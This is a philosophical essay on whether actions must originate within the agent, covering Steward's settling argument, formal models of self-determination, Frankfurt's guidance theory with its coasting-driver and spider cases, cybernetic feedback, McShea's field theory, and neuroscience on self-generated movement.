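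Agent causation is the view that an agent, and not merely an event inside it, causes its actions. Helen Steward defends a related, demanding view in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. Her central idea is that agents settle things. Suppose I raise my arm at noon. Steward would say that until then it was open whether my arm would go up at noon, and that I settled the matter by raising it. If determinism were true, the state of the world long before my birth, together with the laws of nature, would already have settled it, leaving me nothing to settle. Steward concludes that determinism would rule out all action, not only free will. Since there clearly are agents, including many animals, she infers that determinism is false.

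*The libertarian predicament* criticizes the main agent-causal theories for treating the agent's contribution as an extra factor that turns an intentional action into a free one. Steward's theory is unusual in avoiding this criticism, because she thinks that nothing is an action unless an agent settles it.

Steward's argument depends on a strong sense of "settle", in which an agent settles an outcome only if nothing before the action made it inevitable. In an everyday sense, a chairwoman's casting vote settles a motion even if everyone on the committee knew how she would vote, because the motion would have failed if she had voted the other way. Determinism allows this kind of settling, and it isn't obvious that reaching for a cup involves the stronger kind. It would also be surprising if we could learn that the laws of physics are not deterministic just by noticing that animals move.

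### Endogenous activity

Potter and Mitchell defend agent causation as part of ordinary biology. They set out eight criteria for it, all of which they treat as matters of degree. Endogenous activity, meaning activity that the organism generates itself, bears most directly on initiation. "Systems need to internally initiate their actions, to some degree", they write, or they will be mere stimulus-response machines.

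They add this criterion because being separate from the environment is not enough to make something an agent. A cell's membrane prevents many outside changes from affecting what happens inside, but the outside events that do affect the cell might still trigger everything it does. To be an agent, the cell must also have some activity of its own for outside events to influence.

There is plenty of evidence of such activity. Circuits called central pattern generators spontaneously produce rhythms that animals use to walk, swim and fly. People in sensory-deprivation experiments have reported visual hallucinations. Potter and Mitchell cite brain-imaging research showing that task-specific activity typically amounts to only 1 to 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant brain areas. Biologists have also looked for spontaneous behaviour in flies. Potter and Mitchell add that the information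 an animal receives rarely determines what it should do, so animals often have to explore and try things out.

Endogenous activity is a good reason to reject the picture of an animal as a machine that waits for a stimulus, but it is weaker evidence that the animal is the source of its actions. Hallucinations show that the brain is active without much input, but having a hallucination is not an action. A central pattern generator can produce the rhythm of walking without determining where the animal goes or why. Like the random tumbles of *E. coli*, endogenous activity may be necessary for action but not be what makes the agent its source.

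### The regress objection

Any event inside an agent has earlier causes, and tracing them back far enough leads outside the agent. A bacterium tumbles less often because its receptors have responded to sugar. A person's arm moves because motor neurons fire, and these fire partly because of activity in the motor cortex, which in turn depends on what the person has seen and learned. Even a spontaneous burst of brain activity occurs in a brain that the person did not design. It therefore seems arbitrary to say that the action starts at any one event in the chain.

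*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* raises an evolutionary version of this objection against theories that define agency by goal-directedness. If an organism's behaviour is a function of the stimuli it receives, and natural selection produced that function, then natural selection has "pre-decided" what the organism will do. The organism then no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. This is awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues, because natural selection produced the mechanism by which the bacterium regulates its swimming.

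Agent causalists can reply that the chain ends with the agent. *The libertarian predicament* reports their view that an agent isn't the kind of thing that can have a cause, although events in her life, such as her birth, can. So if she causes her arm to rise, there is no further question about what caused her. But this makes it hard to explain why she acts when she does, since she was there all morning and her arm went up only at noon. If we explain the timing by what she saw or wanted at noon, the chain of events continues back past her.

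Potter and Mitchell reply that the structuring causes of what an organism does lie in its own past and that of its ancestors. That past is now built into the organism's structure, so it no longer competes with the organism as a cause. This reply counters the idea that the present stimulus determines everything, but it doesn't answer the evolutionary objection. Those who raise that objection already accept that an organism embodies its history, and they ask why that history should count as the organism's own doing. The same question applies to the drill sergeant's recruits.

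*The Deliberation Model* argues that an agent acts for itself when natural selection has left open what it should do. When a lion approaches a grazing gazelle, one inherited mechanism favours eating and another favours flight. At some distance the two are in balance, and the gazelle breaks the tie by running or staying. The action is the gazelle's own because of how it processes the information, even though the lion set the process off. On this view, agency does not require freedom from outside causes, and a choice with no decisive sensory input would be noise, not agency. This is nearly the opposite of Steward's position.

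It is less clear that natural selection has left the matter open. *The Deliberation Model* says that sensory input determines how strongly each mechanism is activated, and that the more strongly activated one wins. It also argues that selection cannot have shaped a response to the gazelle's exact situation, because that situation is new. But novelty seems to be weak evidence that selection didn't determine the response. A pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, and its designer still determined how it would respond.

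The regress objection is most damaging to theories on which the agent must be an ultimate source of action, with no prior cause. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require this. Their notion of interactional asymmetry compares the agent with its environment during an exchange, and the agent can be the one that regulates the exchange regardless of what made it able to do so.

### A formal model of self-determination

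In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (January 2026), Yoshiyuki Ohmura and two colleagues at the University of Tokyo try to end the regress of causes inside the agent. They think no single event in a network of neurons can count as the initiator of an act, because every such event has earlier causes. They therefore look for a cause at a higher level of description.

The first part of their argument shows why this is difficult. Let x stand for the low-level state of the system, such as the activity of its neurons, and X for a higher-level state that x fixes completely. The average height of a group of people is like this, since it can't change unless someone's height changes. We can write X = b(x). Now suppose that the next low-level state depends on x, on other physical factors v, and on X:

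next x = p(x, v, X)

Because X is just b(x), we can replace it:

next x = p(x, v, b(x))

The right-hand side now contains only x and v. These are enough to predict the next state without X, so the higher level adds nothing. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that beliefs and desires would have no causal role if they were related to the brain in this way.

Their solution is to add something that x does not fix. They introduce a list of symbols, c, which specifies an equation that the system's higher-level functions ought to satisfy. For example, c might require two functions to give the same result in whichever order the system applies them. If they do not, there is an error, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the low-level state to reduce it. Meanwhile, c changes according to a separate law, P:

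next x = p(x, v, error set by c)

next c = P(c, w)

Here w stands for further factors outside the low-level state x. The system settles once the error is gone. When c changes, the system has a new target and starts to move again, which is how the model represents the start of an act. Ohmura and colleagues say that the law P plays the role of "I".

The mathematics shows that if a system contains a state such as c, which the low-level state x does not fix and which follows its own law, then x alone is not enough to predict what the system will do. This is correct, and fairly easy to see once c is in the equations. But the model assumes both c's independence and the feedback that allows c to affect x. Neither assumption comes from evidence about brains, and Ohmura and colleagues say it is unclear how one would intervene on such states in a real brain.

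The independence of c is also doubtful in physical systems. Ohmura and colleagues say their model could be built without violating any physical law. Something physical, perhaps a pattern of connections between neurons, would then have to store c. If we count that store as part of the low-level state, the replacement that made X redundant seems to make c redundant too.

The regress objection also applies to the law P. Ohmura and colleagues say that changes in c depend on present and past experience, so those changes have earlier causes, many of them outside the agent. P must have come from somewhere as well. The model shows how a change in a system's own goals could start it moving without an outside stimulus at that moment. It doesn't show that the system is the ultimate origin of those goals, and Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system might determine meaningful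 goals internally.

### Where the agent ends

To say that an action comes from the agent more than from its environment, one has to separate the two. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no neutral way to do this. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions and split normativity into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets any of the resulting four conditions depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices about how to describe the system.

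One of these choices is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick may treat it as part of herself or as an object, depending on what she is doing. They also describe a learning program that uses a neural network and a random-number generator, and note that the generator could count as part of the agent or part of its environment. If a random number leads the program to try a new move, that move is spontaneous in the first case and externally triggered in the second.

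Another choice is which causes to include. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, whereas the movement of a wall hit by a wrecking ball seems to come from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues draw on a method that Zachary Kenton and others developed for finding agents in diagrams of cause and effect. Whether the method finds an agent in a situation can depend on which variables are used to describe it.

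Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. On the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. There may be many other cases in which every plausible set gives the same answer, and the wrecking ball could well be one of them. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, although some frames may explain what a system does better than others. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame to future work.

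Barandiaran and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. They belong to the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which traces the mind back to the way living things maintain themselves. They argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, then the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end, so some agents must mark themselves off. They also define how a system can do this. A process belongs to the agent if it depends on other processes in the network and also helps to sustain some of them. By this test, a bacterium's enzymes belong to it, but the sugar outside does not, because the sugar sustains the cell without depending on it.

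The worry about an endless series of observers is not very convincing, since the choice of variables for a model need not itself be another agent with its own boundary. The test of mutual dependence is better because it gives a reason for drawing the boundary around the cell that doesn't depend on anyone's convenience. A biologist who drew it halfway through the cell would miss something about how the cell works. The test is harder to apply to an animal that maintains its own nest or a person who relies on a tool every day, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave such cases open. Even for the bacterium, the test shows only where the agent ends. Whether the cell or the gradient regulates the swimming still depends on whether one treats the rate of tumbling as a condition the cell sets or as another variable in the exchange.

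## The view that guidance matters and initiation does not

In *The Problem of Action*, Harry Frankfurt argues that a person is acting if she guides her movements while they are going on. What happened earlier may explain why she moved, but it doesn't make the movement her action. Frankfurt therefore rejects a view shared by Davidson and Steward, who disagree about most of what action involves but both distinguish actions from other movements by their origin.

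### Against defining action by its history

Frankfurt argues against theories that count a movement as an action only because it has the right kind of cause. Butterfill's lecture page *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* quotes three of his objections.

The best known argument for this view concerns deviant causal chains. Frankfurt imagines a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal to his accomplices in a robbery. The plan makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. His intention caused the spill, but he didn't do anything. Frankfurt thinks we can find a case like this for any kind of prior cause a theory might name.

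He also points out that a person in the middle of an action normally knows that she is acting. If actions differed from mere happenings only in their causes, she would have to work this out from how her movement began, but she seems able to tell from what is going on now. Finally, someone who acts is connected to her movements throughout the action, and a theory that covers only earlier causes allows that this connection could end as soon as she starts to move.

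A causal theorist can answer the points about knowledge and contact by saying that the intention continues to sustain the action after it begins. In Butterfill's example, a woman swimming the Channel keeps swimming because of her intention, and climbs into the boat if she abandons that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version of the causal theory by Kieran Setiya in which the agent's desire causes her behaviour and also continues to guide it. Frankfurt and Setiya agree that guidance matters but disagree about whether a mental state must also have caused the movement.

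Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, draws a stronger conclusion from cases like the spilled drink. They trouble us because the agent lacks control, which suggests that control is necessary for action. If it is, no definition that mentions only an action's history can be complete. Di Nucci admits that this doesn't quite follow, since there might be a causal explanation of why we care about control.

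### The spider and the strings

One of Frankfurt's arguments compares a spider walking along the ground with the same spider when a boy pulls strings tied to its legs, moving them in much the same pattern. The spider makes the movements in the first case, but they merely happen to it in the second. Butterfill reconstructs the argument in his lecture *Mind and Reality*.

1. Spiders do some things, and other things merely happen to them.
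2. What people do differs from what happens to them in just the same way.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot be what makes the difference for spiders.
5. So it cannot be what makes the difference for people either.

Butterfill first thought the third premise was safe, but he has since had doubts. Another of his pages, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, brings up *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders, including a species that spits at its attackers. Even if *Portia* plans its attacks, Frankfurt needs only one animal that acts without intentions, and an ordinary garden spider would do.

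The second premise is easier to resist. A causal theorist can distinguish the contrast between moving and being moved, which applies to spiders as well as to us, from the contrast between what we do on purpose and everything else. Frankfurt's argument would then show only that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require intention, which still matters if we want to define goal-directed behaviour.

The example doesn't yet show that initiation is irrelevant. The immediate cause of the spider's movement is inside it when it walks and outside it when the boy pulls the strings. So we can distinguish the two cases by where the cause is just as well as by whether the spider guides the movement. To separate the two criteria, Frankfurt needs a case in which something outside the agent produces the movement but the agent still guides it.

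### The driver who does nothing

Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. Frankfurt holds that the car is still under his guidance, because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Guidance in this sense is an ability, which an agent can have without doing anything. Di Nucci points out that this avoids a circle, because if guiding were itself something the agent did, we would be explaining action by appeal to another action.

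One might object that the driver did start the car's descent, by driving to the top of the hill. So suppose instead that he has parked on the slope and the handbrake slips. He sees that the car is rolling gently towards home, takes hold of the wheel and lets it roll. He didn't set the car moving, but from then on he is driving it down the hill. A defender of initiation can reply that a new action, letting the car roll, began inside him when he took the wheel. But only his guidance began then, and the movement he guides had already started without him.

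Alfred Mele objects that the driver couldn't be satisfied with the car's course unless he had some desire or intention about it. It is then natural to say that he is coasting because he wants to, and to read this "because" causally. Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that we can attribute such an intention to the driver, but a causal theory needs the attribution to be necessary. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, and he doesn't intervene because coasting is taking him there.

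Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions, which discusses a bystander who fails to rescue a drowning child. Sartorio argues that he fails to jump in because he didn't form an intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay put. If coasting is likewise a failure to intervene, an intention to coast doesn't explain it. The comparison is imperfect, since a driver who is watching the road is doing more than failing to brake. Di Nucci also allows that intervening might take some intention, such as the intention to get home. I think this is a significant concession, because a driver who didn't care where the car went would have no reason to brake for a bend. Guidance seems to require the agent to have some goal, though this goal need not have started the movement.

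In another paper, *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci discusses a case in which someone other than the driver initiates a turn. Jones is about to drive past an exit when Black grabs the wheel, steers the car into the exit lane and lets go. Jones then drives the rest of the way. If guidance is what matters, driving the rest of the way is Jones's own action, provided he can still stop or turn back.

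The test may count too many people as guides, though. Di Nucci notes that Black seems to take part in what Jones does if he keeps the power to intervene, even if he never uses it. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal is in the same position, and we wouldn't normally say she is driving. In a related case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. She guides both arms, but only the movement of the right arm is an action. Guidance apparently has to be direct, and philosophers have found it hard to say what directness is. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds problems in the versions of the theory that philosophers have developed for passive, automatic and habitual actions.

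### Being able to stop

According to Bonicalzi and Haggard's *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, Yair Levy holds that intentional actions are bodily movements that we can continue or stop at will. For example, Mary can stop raising her arm to ask a question, but she can't stop herself from gasping. On this view, how a movement began doesn't affect whether it is intentional. Levy also denies that we can break an intentional action down into a movement and a mental cause. He treats intentional actions as basic items in our psychology, like beliefs and desires.

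Bonicalzi and Haggard find the comparison unhelpful. We expect James to control whether he slaps Martin, but not to control his wish to hurt Martin in the same way. They accept that being able to stop is an important part of control, but object that Levy doesn't explain where that control comes from. His test also gives doubtful results for some ordinary movements. A concertgoer can often hold back a cough until the end of a song, but that doesn't make the cough intentional when it comes.

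### Feedback

Frankfurt's idea that behaviour is purposive when something is ready to correct it has a forerunner in engineering. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). A shell can't correct its course, so the gunners had to get everything right before they fired. This work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay that Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

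They define purpose by what an observer can measure, namely how outside events change an object and how the object changes its surroundings. They classify behaviour in three steps.

1. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a bird soaring on rising air, because the energy that the bird controls stays outside it.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, although people use clocks for a purpose.
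3. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it involves negative feedback. Signals from the goal then correct the object's behaviour as it approaches.

A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets all three conditions. A snake that strikes at a frog behaves purposefully but without feedback, because the strike ends before anything the snake sees could alter it.

The energy condition concerns only where the power comes from, so behaviour can be active even when something outside the agent triggers it. A finger on a trigger, for example, releases the energy in a cartridge without supplying it. But the condition excludes some behaviour that seems well guided. Gravity supplies the energy for Frankfurt's coasting car, so the car's movement would be passive. Rosenblueth and colleagues also class the soaring bird as passive, while Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a gliding bird controls its own flight.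 *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early review of these ideas, treats energy as irrelevant and emphasises signals that travel round a closed path. This approach seems better if we are interested in goals, because the bird corrects its course wherever its lift comes from.

A small calculation shows what feedback adds. Suppose pressing a button starts two objects moving from a point 16 metres from a target. One, the corrector, halves its remaining distance at each step. The other is a perfectly aimed ballistic launch, which covers 2 metres per step and lands after eight steps. Just after the second step, a gust pushes each object back 6 metres without changing the launch's speed.

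| Step | Corrector: metres to target | Launch: metres to target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| After the gust | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 6 |

If d is the distance to the target, the corrector follows the rule

next d = d / 2

Each step halves the effect of the gust along with everything else, so after six steps the gust accounts for only 6/64 of a metre, or about 9 centimetres. The launch still misses by the full 6 metres.

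Without the gust, the launch would have hit the target exactly, and the corrector would have missed it by 6 centimetres. Someone who watched only an undisturbed run might therefore have thought the launch was the better example of goal-directed behaviour. The same button started both objects, so what set them off can't explain the difference between them.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to describe goal-directed systems by how they behave under changed conditions. Two properties from this tradition have become standard, and *Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012) defines both. Persistence is returning to a path after an error, and plasticity is finding the same path from different starting points. The corrector shows persistence when it recovers from the gust. It also shows plasticity. If there is no gust but both objects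 start 20 metres away, the corrector is 8 centimetres from the target after eight steps, while the launch lands 4 metres short.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Lee and McShea propose to measure persistence and plasticity from a system's behaviour, which makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. Based on the calculation, we could measure persistence by how much of a disturbance remains after a certain time, which is 1/64 for the corrector and all of it for the launch. We could measure plasticity by comparing the spread of the starting points with the spread of the end points. These are only illustrations, and a real measure would also have to deal with noise and moving goals.

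A marble in a bowl of syrup would score well on both measures, because it slides back to the bottom after a push and gets there from anywhere on the side. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the response be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because the slope that carries it back depends on where the push left it. But a person's shivering can vary independently of the cold, since illness or alcohol can stop it while the room stays just as cold.

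Frankfurt's definition similarly requires that whatever explains the disturbance not also explain the correction. Suppose a gust blows a dinghy off course, then bounces off a harbour wall and blows it back. The same gust explains both movements, so the dinghy was not steered back on course.

### When the surroundings do the guiding

Persistence and plasticity show that something is guiding a system, but not where the guidance comes from. Butterfill notes that a web guides a spider's steps across it, much as roads guide a driver. Frankfurt can't hold that guidance from any source makes a movement an action, so he needs to explain when guidance belongs to the agent.

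The biologist Daniel McShea gives the surroundings a much larger role. He argues that every seemingly goal-directed system consists of something moving within a larger structure that directs it. He calls this structure a field. His example in *Recent Research*, a summary of his work, is a torpedo homing in on a ship, where the field is the sound spreading out from the ship. If the torpedo veers off, the sound still surrounds it and can direct it back. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that describing a system's inner mechanisms isn't enough to make sense of its goal-directedness, and that fields supply what is missing.

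This view is externalist because even the guidance comes from outside the thing that has the goal, but it doesn't require the surroundings to have a mind. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses dung beetles, which use light in the sky to keep their direction as they leave a pile of dung, and stresses that nobody has to attribute intentions to the light. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, says that the field leaves the entity partly free to wander, and that persistence and plasticity appear when freedom and direction are in balance. A train can't show persistence in this sense because its rails prevent it from ever leaving its path.

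Field theory is right that a torpedo can't find a ship without outside information about where the ship is. But the examples also show how much the entity itself contributes. Dung beetles set off in different directions under the same sky, so the light helps each beetle hold its course but doesn't determine what that course is. Young sunflowers turn back towards the east during the night, before there is any sunlight to follow, although *Field goals*, a conference abstract, says that a sunflower's head would stop moving without the sun's rays.

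"External" in this theory also means external to the directed entity, not necessarily to the agent. McShea speculates that when a person wants something, the directed entities are her thoughts and behaviour. Whatever directs them could then be another, larger part of her, external to her thoughts and behaviour but internal to her as a person.

A field theorist would say that the sugar gradient is the field that guides a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The cell shows plasticity, because it tends to reach the sugar from many starting points, and persistence, because it gets back on course after a random tumble. But many chemicals repel bacteria, and the same cell swims down a gradient of one of those. The gradient provides a direction, but the cell's make-up determines whether it swims up or down. If we turn the cell round so that it swims away from the sugar, it starts to tumble more often,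 while the gradient stays much as it was. The correction happens in the cell, which is a good reason to say that the cell guides itself by means of the gradient. This holds whether the cell or the sugar set off the swimming.

### Guided missiles

A guided missile carries its own fuel and corrects its course by feedback, so it meets all three of the 1943 conditions, but few people would call it an agent. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the feedback account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in 1950 with a question quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*: if a car chases a man to run him down, what important difference does it make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a machine is steering?

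Initiation perhaps matters little to the car's behaviour. A guidance theorist can accept that the missile's behaviour is goal-directed but deny that the missile acts. Frankfurt separates goal-directed behaviour from action. When someone's pupils widen in the dark, the movement is purposive because a mechanism adjusts it, but she doesn't guide that mechanism. The missile also has a mechanism that adjusts its movement, but there may be no agent in it to whom the guidance belongs.

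The missile's inability to start itself doesn't seem to be why it isn't an agent. Engineers could add a timer that launched it at random moments with no outside signal. Its launches would then be stimulus-independent, but the missile would be no closer to being an agent.

### Throws that are too fast to correct

A darts player presents the opposite problem. Her final swing lasts a fraction of a second, which leaves little or no time for what she sees to change it, and she can't correct the dart's path once it has left her hand. She is certainly acting, but her throw involves hardly any guidance if guidance means correcting a movement while it is under way.

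Frankfurt's appeal to readiness doesn't help much here. The coasting driver could brake, but the darts player can't usefully intervene in the last part of her throw. A better reply is to look at a longer stretch of behaviour. She takes up her stance, aims and draws back her arm, and she can stop until quite late. If she stands a little to the left, she adjusts her aim, which is a kind of plasticity. If one dart lands too high, she throws the next one lower.

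I think this reply works, but it means Frankfurt is wrong if he holds that nothing before a movement bears on whether it is an action. In a fast throw, most of the control comes before the final movement, so how the agent prepares and launches that movement matters a great deal. The throw still doesn't need a spontaneous start. The thrower could wait for a whistle, and her aim would be just as much her own.

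### Whose standard?

Defenders of the agent-as-source view will object that this leaves out the most important thing, which is the source of the standard that every correction requires. They hold that guidance is the agent's own only if the agent also sets the standard, as a living cell does. A missile's standard comes from the people who built it.

If setting a standard means choosing it, the requirement is too strong. It would exclude the spider, which didn't choose to need food, and many human actions. A courier guides her van even when a dispatcher chose the route. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the standard come from how the agent is organised. A guidance theorist could add this condition and still reject any requirement about what starts the behaviour, because where a goal comes from is separate from what triggers a movement in pursuit of it.

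The objection does expose a gap in Frankfurt's account, however. He needs to explain what makes a spider's guidance of its legs its own, when a person's control of her pupils isn't hers. Research on spiders makes this harder. *A spider in motion* (Barth 2020) reviews the many sense organs that help spiders adjust their movements to changing conditions. But some of this adjustment may take place in the legs. Scientific American reports on a study by Fritz Vollrath and Thiemo Krink, who filmed cross spiders with some half-length, partly regrown legs. These spiders built webs as quickly and as well as spiders with eight full-length legs. The researchers would have expected small delays if the brain had been working out how to compensate. They think the brain sends basic commands and each leg uses its own sensors to adjust its movements.

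Guidance theorists could still attribute the local corrections to the whole spider, not just to its legs, if the rest of the spider can redirect or stop them, as when it breaks off building to attack a fly. A person can't stop her pupils from widening in the same way. This answer gives the whole agent a role, as the source view requires, but that role is to redirect behaviour already under way, which the agent need not have started.

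## The view that internal initiation is a matter of degree

Frankfurt could set aside the question of how a movement starts, but neuroscientists have often defined voluntary action by how it starts, as "internally generated" action. Arguments about this definition have led some of them to hold that an action can start within the agent to a greater or lesser degree.

### What brain damage does to uncued movement

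Passingham, Bengtsson and Lau (2010), in *Medial frontal cortex*, review evidence that the distinction between self-generated and cued movement corresponds to a division in the brain. They give the example of a dog that comes up of its own accord and gets a scratch on the back. The first change is in the dog, whereas if it had come up because someone had put down food, the first change would have been in its surroundings.

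The evidence concerns two regions of the frontal lobes. The medial frontal cortex, on the inner surfaces where the two halves of the brain face each other, includes the supplementary motor area (SMA) and the pre-SMA just in front of it. The lateral premotor cortex is on the outer surface. In one recording study, 89 per cent of SMA cells fired mainly or only when monkeys moved without a cue, compared with 39 per cent of cells in the premotor cortex.

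A cell can fire before a movement without helping to cause it, so studies in which experimenters remove part of the brain are better evidence. In one study, experimenters removed the SMA and pre-SMA from both halves of monkeys' brains and tested the animals in the dark, where nothing visible could prompt a movement. The monkeys were free to raise an arm at any time but rarely did. They started moving fairly normally in response to a tone, so they had not simply lost the ability to move.

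Other experiments compared damage to the two regions.

| Task | Outside cue | SMA and pre-SMA removed | Lateral premotor cortex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm at any time | None | Few movements | About the usual number, but less accurate |
| Learn to pull, turn and lift in that order | None for the order | Failed to learn | Learned without difficulty |
| Make the movement that a colour stands for | The colour | No more errors than normal | Severe impairment |

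Each kind of damage mostly spared the tasks that the other impaired. If the uncued tasks were simply harder, damage to the premotor cortex should have disrupted them as well. Experimenters got a similar result when they temporarily silenced the SMA or pre-SMA with a drug. The monkeys could still carry out a sequence of movements if visual cues specified each step, but they did very badly from memory.

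This is good evidence that the brain prepares cued and uncued movements in partly different ways, but not that each region works on only one kind. Some cells in both regions fire in both conditions, and people with damage that includes the SMA are slower to react to a light. Passingham and colleagues accept this, and say that in real life the brain works as a whole.

Later research on people complicates the picture. *Elucidating the neural circuitry underlying planning of internally-guided voluntary action* (Marneweck and Flamand, 2016) discusses two studies that support different conclusions. In one, stimulating the SMA with magnetic pulses increased the readiness potential, which precedes self-paced movements, but not a similar signal that precedes cued ones. Stimulating the upper part of the lateral premotor cortex did the reverse, as one would expect from the monkey results.

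In the other study, Ariani and colleagues asked volunteers in a brain scanner to plan one of three movements and carry it out after a sound. The movements were gripping an object between finger and thumb, gripping it with the whole hand, and touching it. Sometimes a coloured cue specified the movement, and sometimes the volunteers chose it. The areas that preferentially represented freely chosen plans were in the lateral frontal, parietal and temporal cortex, and none was in the medial frontal cortex.

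These results may be compatible, because the volunteers and the monkeys had different things to decide. Brass and Haggard distinguish deciding what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. Ariani's volunteers chose what to do but acted when they heard the sound, whereas the monkeys in the dark chose when to act. An action can therefore be internally generated in one respect and cued in another.

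### The dispute over "self-generated"

Passingham and colleagues count an action as self-generated if outside cues do not "uniquely specify the response", even if something outside the agent triggers it. In one experiment they discuss, monkeys had the same keys in front of them in two conditions. In the cued condition the keys lit up one after another, and in the other the monkeys had to remember the order. The keys prompted a response in both conditions, but only the lights specified which key came next.

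This allows for intermediate cases. If an experimenter says a noun and asks for a verb that goes with it, the noun narrows the choice but doesn't determine it. "Ball" might lead to "throw" or "kick", but is unlikely to lead to "boil". Passingham and colleagues conclude that the distinction between self-generated and externally guided action is rarely absolute and "often one of degree".

Passingham and colleagues were replying to Parashkev Nachev and others, who in 2008 had challenged the role of the SMA in self-generated action. The challenge was partly about confounds. A cued response can become routine, for example, while deciding for oneself does not, so a difference in brain activity might reflect the effort involved. Passingham and colleagues answer that when researchers made the cued task demanding too, the difference disappeared in the prefrontal cortex but remained in the pre-SMA.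 Free choice might also create a conflict between the available actions, but an experiment comparing free choice with deliberately conflicting cues found that they activated different areas. A third worry is that volunteers told to choose freely try to be random, and so have to keep their last few moves in mind. This can't explain the results from the monkeys in the dark, who had no such instruction.

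They concede that it is vague to say that "inner cues" generate an action, and they list some conditions that could take the place of a cue:

- a certain time has passed
- the animal has just made the previous movement in a series
- the animal has a goal that it has learned to reach by a certain movement
- its goal has changed, for instance because it has eaten its fill of one food
- an expected reward has failed to arrive

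The list makes the proposal easier to test, but it also weakens the idea that self-generated actions begin inside the animal. A missing reward is a fact about the animal's surroundings, even if the animal notices it only because it expected one.

Nachev returned to the subject with Masud Husain in *Action and the fallacy of the 'internal'* (2010), which raised a difficulty that Marneweck and Flamand describe as the arguable "experimental intractability" of internal causes. An experimenter can sound a tone or withhold it, but can't do the same with a decision. Passingham and his colleagues responded with *Is it fallacious to talk of self-generated action?*. Their earlier list partly answers the difficulty, because experimenters can vary how long an animal has waited or how much it has eaten, and then see whether its behaviour changes. But they are then varying a condition for the decision,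 not the decision itself.

Schüür and Haggard (2011), in *What are self-generated actions?*, found two definitions in Passingham's work. The first defines a self-generated action as an operant action, such as a dog coming up of its own accord. The second defines it as an action that the circumstances do not fully determine. They thought the second definition draws on what acting feels like, which may be a poor guide. They still agreed with Passingham that self-generated actions exist, and held that these are distinct from operant actions.

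They also warned that a definition by degree risks a regress, much like the one agent-as-source theories face. If a volunteer's button press is self-generated to the extent that some process inside her was involved, we can ask whether that process was itself self-generated. Schüür and Haggard sketched an alternative definition meant to avoid the regress and still be usable in experiments.

Sukhvinder Obhi continued the exchange with a commentary, *The troublesome distinction between self-generated and externally triggered action* (2012). He had earlier helped to draw that distinction sharply in *Internally generated and externally triggered actions are physically distinct and independently controlled* (Obhi and Haggard, 2004). Schüür and Haggard replied to his commentary in *On capturing the essence of self-generated action* (2012). By then, even researchers who used the distinction in their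 experiments were arguing about how to define it.

### The power to refrain

In *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2014), Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that voluntary behaviour exercises a "two-way power to do or refrain from doing". On this view, we can't tell whether a movement is voluntary from the presence of a trigger. A patient might kick on purpose just as the doctor taps her knee. To find out, we would have to ask whether she could have kept her leg still, and whether she can make the same kick without a tap.

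Nachev and Hacker also doubt that any particular kind of inner event must come before a voluntary action. People usually act without feeling an urge to do so, and feel urges mostly when they are holding something back, such as a sneeze. Most voluntary actions do not follow a prior intention either. Nachev and Hacker point out that many brain pathways are active at once before a movement, so the earliest event need not be the most important. An event matters to the extent that the movement depends on it. This is useful to anyone who thinks that initiation comes in degrees, because dependence, unlike being first, can be stronger or weaker.

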